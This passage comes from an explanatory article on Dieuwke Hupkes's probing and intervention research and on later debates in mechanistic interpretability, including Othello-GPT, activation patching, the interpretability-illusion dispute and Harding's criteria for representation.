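| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Across all four kinds of network they tested, keeping the property constant never lowered the probe's accuracy by more than about 2.6 points. Memorised words can't explain this, because the words that reveal the property differed between the probe's training and test data.

Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. In a separate comparison on the full training data, the tense score of the same kind of LSTM fell from 82.5% to 61.4% when it started with random vectors. But even with random vectors, holding the property constant made little difference. In an artificial task, the network only had to compare the first letters of two strings. The experimenters had scattered the letter "c" at random, and a probe could also tell, well above chance,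 whether a string contained it.

The automatic rules that selected sentences by tense and number agreed with the probing labels only 88 to 89% of the time, so some sentences with the other value were probably included. There seem to be too few of them to explain scores this close. The result is also less of a problem for Hupkes's agreement study than for probing in general, because a language model needs grammatical number to predict verbs.

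The same mismatch appears at the level of single units. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) ranked the 768 units in a layer of multilingual BERT by their importance for properties such as tense and number, then altered the top-ranked units to see how the output changed. Two rankings came from probes, and a third compared each unit's average activation for different labels. The third ranking's units did not excel in probing, but the network used them more. Hupkes advises confirming a probe by ablating the units it identifies, but these results suggest that the probe may identify the wrong ones.

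### Syntax from shuffled sentences

Hupkes co-authored a study in which probe results were misleading. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) trained versions of RoBERTa, a transformer that fills in hidden words, on text in which the words of each sentence were shuffled. For another version, they kept some four-word chunks intact. They then ran probes on the networks, and also tested them without a probe by hiding a word and checking whether the network gave the grammatical form a higher probability. All the test sentences had normal word order.

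| Test | Normal text | Four-word chunks | Fully shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe: grammatical parent (newspaper text) | 87.0% | 85.6% | 79.4% |
| Probe: subject number | 85.1% | 85.7% | 83.5% |
| Probe: depth of the syntax tree | 36.0% | 40.1% | 40.2% |
| No probe: verb agreement, Linzen and colleagues' sentences | 91.2% | 66.9% | 59.0% |
| No probe: grammatical word choice, a third test set | 88.1% | 70.7% | 70.7% |

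A probe can read the subject's number almost as well from the fully shuffled network as from the normal one, yet the shuffled network is not much better than chance at choosing a verb that agrees with the subject. The probe for tree depth even scores higher on the shuffled network than on the normal one. Another network was trained on words drawn at random by frequency, with no real sentences, and the probe for grammatical parents still scored 80.1%. Someone who saw only that score might have concluded that the network had learned a good deal of syntax.

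Some results fit this pattern less well. A probe for whether two neighbouring words had been swapped scored 81.8% on the network trained on normal text and 58.4% on the one trained on fully shuffled text. On Gulordava and colleagues' agreement sentences, the normal and shuffled networks scored about the same, although these scores varied widely between training runs. The shuffled networks were also never trained on normal word order, which may have hurt their verb choices regardless of what they had learned about number.

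The two tests of number also give the network different input. The probe uses a state computed over the whole sentence, including the verb, so it can get the number from the verb's form. In the agreement test, the verb is hidden and the network has to find the right noun. The probe could therefore score 83.5% for subject number even if the network can't identify which noun is the subject.

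## Her 2021 experiments and later mechanistic interpretability

In 2021 Hupkes and her colleagues also wrote two papers in which they trained diagnostic classifiers and then checked them against the network's own output. They compared weights in one and changed the network's states in the other.

### "Any" and "ever"

English speakers accept "Mary didn't eat any cookies" but not "Mary ate any cookies". Linguists call words like "any" and "ever" negative polarity items. These words generally need a downward monotone environment, where a statement about a general term implies the same statement about a more specific one. For example, "Mary didn't eat cookies" implies "Mary didn't eat chocolate cookies". Without the negation, the environment is upward monotone, and the specific statement implies the general one.

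In *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing* (2021), Jumelet, Denić and colleagues trained five LSTMs using the same design and Wikipedia text that Gulordava and colleagues had used. They then trained a linear diagnostic classifier to tell the two environments apart from the hidden state just before the polarity item. It was 97% accurate on a mixture of nine sentence types. When they trained it on eight types and tested it on the ninth, accuracy ranged from 97% (for determiners such as "no") to 66% (for superlatives), so the classifier relied partly on cues specific to each type.

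To find out whether the network uses the same information, they compared the classifier's weights with those of the network's output layer. That layer has a weight vector *w*ₖ for each word *k* in the vocabulary, and the word's score is

score(*k*) = *w*ₖ·*h* + *b*ₖ

The classifier has a single weight vector *v*, which is the same length as each word vector. Jumelet and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between *v* and each of the 50,000 word vectors, then ranked the words. Eleven polarity items had a median rank of 9, and the best possible median for eleven words is 6.

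This is close to calculating the effect of an intervention without running it. Adding δ*v* to the hidden state changes a word's score by δ(*w*ₖ·*v*), so moving the state in the classifier's direction should favour "any" and "ever" over almost every other word. The match is not exact because cosine similarity ignores the length of the vectors. The calculation works only at the last layer, where a single linear step turns the hidden state into scores.

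The classifier might have learned only to detect that a polarity item was coming. To check, the team trained new networks on text that excluded every sentence containing any of 40 such expressions, and a classifier still reached 95%. They also trained networks on text in which polarity items never appeared in one sentence type. These networks still preferred the right environment in 65% to 89% of pairs, depending on the type, compared with 72% to 93% before. The table shows how the median rank changed when the classifier was trained on one sentence type.

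| Sentence type | Example | Normal text | No polarity items in this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverb | A lady rarely ever… | 14 | 35 |
| Negated sentence | The dancer was not saying that the guy had profited yet | 28 | 1,152 |
| Conditional | If the dancers see any… | 1,121 | 6,634 |
| Simple question | Did the boy ever listen? | 14,124 | 28,670 |

Jumelet and colleagues call the change slight, which understates the drop for negated sentences. A rank of 1,152 is still far better than the 25,000 expected by chance, but the connection is much weaker. They left control tasks like Hewitt and Liang's to future work.

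### German plurals

Dankers, Langedijk and colleagues (2021), in *Generalising to German Plural Noun Classes*, ran both control tasks and interventions. They trained five LSTM networks to read a German noun letter by letter, along with its gender, and write its plural. German has five main plural endings, counting no ending as one, and their frequencies range from 44.7% for -(e)n to 3.5% for -er. In each network, an encoder reads the noun and a decoder writes the plural, and the decoder gets information about the noun only through the encoder's final state.

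The diagnostic classifiers predicted which ending the network would produce. On meaningless labels, they reached an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of up to 41%. On the real task, they did no better than a simple rule based on gender and the last two letters, and worse for the rare endings -er and -s. A classifier might therefore have extracted the gender and letters from the network's state and computed the ending itself.

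The team then intervened on nouns to which the network had given the wrong ending. They used the same gradient push toward the right answer as Giulianelli and colleagues, but with a step size of 2 instead of 0.5. These are the results for networks after five of 25 rounds of training:

| Correct ending | Corrected | Another wrong ending | No longer a well-formed plural |
|---|---|---|---|
| -(e)n | 43% | 1.3% | 13% |
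| -er | 25% | 2.0% | 12% |
| -e | 21% | 1.5% | 5.8% |
| no ending | 18% | 7.5% | 12% |
| -s | 8.7% | 4.9% | 15% |

In the remaining cases, the network kept its original ending. An arbitrary disturbance should have spread the nouns across all the wrong endings, so the results for -(e)n are good evidence that the network uses what the classifier found. For -s, the intervention made more plurals wrong than it corrected. That could mean the network doesn't use the information, but the classifiers were also worst at rare endings, so the direction they provided may have been poor.

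Hupkes still used probing in these papers but added a further test. Both papers used a classifier to find a direction, then used the comparison of weights or the push to test whether that direction mattered to the output. In a footnote, Dankers and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier may learn the task instead of extracting information, and they respond with the control tasks and the interventions. Hupkes continued to work on interventions until at least 2022, when she co-authored a paper with Nicola De Cao, Leon Schmid and Ivan Titov on sparse interventions in language models.

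### The same push in Othello-GPT

A better-known experiment of this kind comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the components and steps inside a network that produce its output. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random games of Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's black and white discs. The network, Othello-GPT, saw only lists of moves and had to predict a legal next move. After training, its error rate was 0.01%.

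They trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time on the trained network, not much better than 26.7% on an untrained one. Adding a hidden layer to the probes cut the error to 1.7% on the trained network, but it stayed above 25% on the untrained one. This is a good answer to the worry about complex probes, because the extra flexibility greatly reduced the error only on the trained network.

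Li and colleagues used the same kind of gradient step as the 2018 agreement study, but moved the activations toward a board that differed from the real one in a single square. They changed the activations at the latest move in layers four to eight, one after another, because later layers would otherwise bring back information about the old board. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting missing legal moves and predicted illegal moves as errors. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game could produce.

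Li and colleagues pushed the state toward something false, a control missing from the 2018 experiment, in which the team only pushed toward the right verb. The effect was also far larger than in 2018. Li and colleagues cite neither Giulianelli and colleagues nor any paper by Hupkes, but they say they followed Belinkov's recommendation to intervene. His review describes the 2018 experiment, so there may be an indirect link.

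Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board is essentially non-linear, but the title of a follow-up on the same network, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), suggests that it is linear. The choice of labels can produce such a disagreement. Suppose the network stores whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. To recover the disc's colour, a probe has to combine this with whose turn it is, and that combination is an exclusive-or, which no linear probe can compute. A linear probe may therefore score poorly only because the researcher's labels describe the property differently from how the network stores it.

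### Swapping states between inputs

Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a stricter test, the interchange intervention, which many researchers call activation patching. They run the network on one input (the source), save part of its internal state, and insert it into a run on another input (the base). They then make the corresponding swap in a hypothesised algorithm and compare the two outputs. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the percentage of swaps for which the outputs agree. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if every intervention on the algorithm has a matching intervention on the network with the same effect.

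On Hupkes's arithmetic task, this kind of swap could help test whether the network uses the cumulative or the recursive strategy, because the two predict different answers. Suppose the base is (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), which equals −1, the source is (8 − ((4 − 3) + 7)), which equals 0, and the swap happens just after the "3". Under the cumulative strategy, the running total in the source is 7, and putting that into the base and subtracting the remaining 7 gives 0. Under the recursive strategy, the current result in the source is 1, and putting that into the base gives 5 − (1 + 7) = −3. The 2016 study could only compare how well classifiers read the network's states.

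The catch is that the researcher has to swap only the part of the state that holds the variable. Swapping the whole state gives 0 under either strategy, because a recurrent network has nothing else to remember the first half of the sum by. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, therefore learns which directions to swap by training them to produce the predicted outputs. For one direction *v* of length 1, the new state is

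*h*_new = *h*_base + (*v*·*h*_source − *v*·*h*_base) *v*

### When a successful intervention misleads

Hupkes had treated a successful intervention as clear evidence of a causal role. But in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed how an intervention can succeed by activating a normally inactive pathway in the network.

Their toy network copies its input *x*. It computes three activations, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃. Only *h*₃ carries the input to the output. *h*₁ holds the input but has no effect on the output, and *h*₂ could affect the output but is always zero. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping along the direction halfway between *h*₁ and *h*₂ changes the state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, so the swap works perfectly even though the network never uses that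 direction to pass its input to the output.

They found a similar effect in the language model GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences about two people, such as Mary and John, in which John gives something to someone and the right next word is "Mary". They looked for directions that encode which name comes first, in one feed-forward layer and in the residual stream (the running sum of all earlier layers' outputs). They then measured how much a swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of more than 100% means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

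| What they swapped | Reduction in preference | Predictions that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, minus the part with no effect on the layer's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, minus the corresponding part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping the entire feed-forward layer did not help, but swapping one direction within it had a sizeable effect. Most of that effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore. They don't reject such swaps in general, because the direction in the residual stream passed the same check.

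Wu and colleagues reply that these are facts about distributed representations, not illusions. They point out that *h*₃, the activation that carries the signal in the toy network, would also fail the check, because removing the part of that direction that the output weights ignore leaves only 20% of its effect. They also regard 4.2% of flipped predictions as a failure to find anything, and note that the preference measure can reach 50% when a probability falls only from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often share a signal, so three components with an effect of this size could together flip the prediction.

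Wu and colleagues are right that the check cannot define an illusion by itself, but the toy example is still a valid objection to Hupkes's claim. *h*₂ is zero for every input, so the network's response to the state (3, 2, 1) shows what it could do, not how it normally copies its input.

A diagnostic classifier is probably less prone to this problem than distributed alignment search. It is trained to predict a property, not to change the output, and putting weight on an activation that never varies does little to improve prediction. Hupkes's advice to confirm results by ablation also helps if the researcher ablates single units. In the toy network, switching off *h*₁ or *h*₂ changes nothing, while switching off *h*₃ brings the output to zero. Ablating the misleading direction does not help, because with an input of 1 it turns (1, 0, 1) into (0.5, −0.5, 1), which also gives an output of zero.

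### Complex maps and complex probes

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) raise a more general problem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Before swapping, a researcher can transform the network's state with a reversible function, swap part of the result, and transform it back. Distributed alignment search uses a linear function, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require one. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the function can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs lead to different states, so the state always keeps the information the function needs to compute the algorithm's variables.

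Their experiments support this. With non-linear functions, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the task with Mary and John, even in language models with random weights, which cannot do it. As training progressed, simpler functions were enough for a perfect match, so the complexity needed gives some information about what a network has learned. But Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

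This repeats the earlier dispute over probes, and Tiago Pimentel co-authored papers in both. In 2020 he and his colleagues argued that a perfect probe could recover anything in the sentence from the network's states, even in a random network. The new proof shows that a sufficiently flexible intervention can find any algorithm there. Hupkes's 2018 warning that a complex classifier may infer features the network does not use therefore applies to interventions too. The proof does not make her own interventions trivial, because they used simple classifiers. But using a linear map assumes something about how networks store information, and a successful intervention alone cannot justify that assumption. Running the same procedure on an untrained network is a sensible minimum check.

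### What counts as a representation

Harding (2023), a co-author of the 2018 agreement study, later took up the question as a philosopher. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding proposes three criteria for saying that a network's activations represent a property:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the network uses that information to perform its task.
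- Misrepresentation: the activations can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property for a particular input.

The first two match the distinction between encoded and used information. The third, misrepresentation, is needed to explain errors. Suppose that BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it took "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation makes sense only if BERT's activations can misrepresent a word's part of speech. Harding uses probes to define two interventions, one that ablates the information to test for use and one that corrects it to test for misrepresentation.

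By these criteria, the 2018 experiment was mainly a test of misrepresentation, because the team corrected the states and some wrong verbs became right. The criterion also separates two kinds of error that verb accuracy does not distinguish. When units 776 and 988 encoded the correct grammatical number but the network still chose the wrong verb, the error came from elsewhere in the network, not from misrepresentation in those units.

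Some applications of probes don't require the network to use the information the probe detects. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites a report by Goodfire, an interpretability company, on using probes in production at Rakuten to detect personal information. The relevant measures for such a filter are how much personal information it catches and how often it raises a false alarm. It doesn't matter whether the probe computes part of the answer itself. The probe must still work on new kinds of text, where one that learned an accidental cue may fail. Whether the network uses the information becomes important again if someone wants to explain the network's behaviour or change it through the probe.

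### Hupkes's later work

Hupkes came to interpretability through a doctoral project that was meant to build a neural parser. In an undated interview from those years, she says this seemed overambitious "if we don't yet understand what neural models are doing". The work gave her "a tool box" for finding out, and by the time of the interview she had moved on to how networks could generalise in more human-like ways. A profile by Proff (2020), *Lightening up the black box*, describes her methods for looking inside networks but mostly quotes her on research careers and industry.

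Her more recent work is mainly on generalisation and evaluation. An older version of Hupkes's homepage highlights the arithmetic and agreement papers. By August 2025, she had replaced them with a review of research on generalisation, a study of whether language models are consistent across wordings and languages, and the paper on Meta's Llama 3 models, for which she led the evaluation of pretraining. The description of her 2021 interview on The Thesis Review, a podcast about dissertations, mentions hierarchical structure, compositionality and networks as explanatory models of human language. The summary of her July 2025 interview in Women in AI Research's *All Episodes* lists generalisation, robustness, evaluation and how language models handle grammar. Neither summary mentions mechanistic interpretability, and the profile and the earlier interview contain no comment from her on it. She published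 her arguments about probes and interventions before most of the work on Othello-GPT and causal abstraction, so we can't infer from them whether she would side with Makelov and colleagues or with Wu and colleagues.
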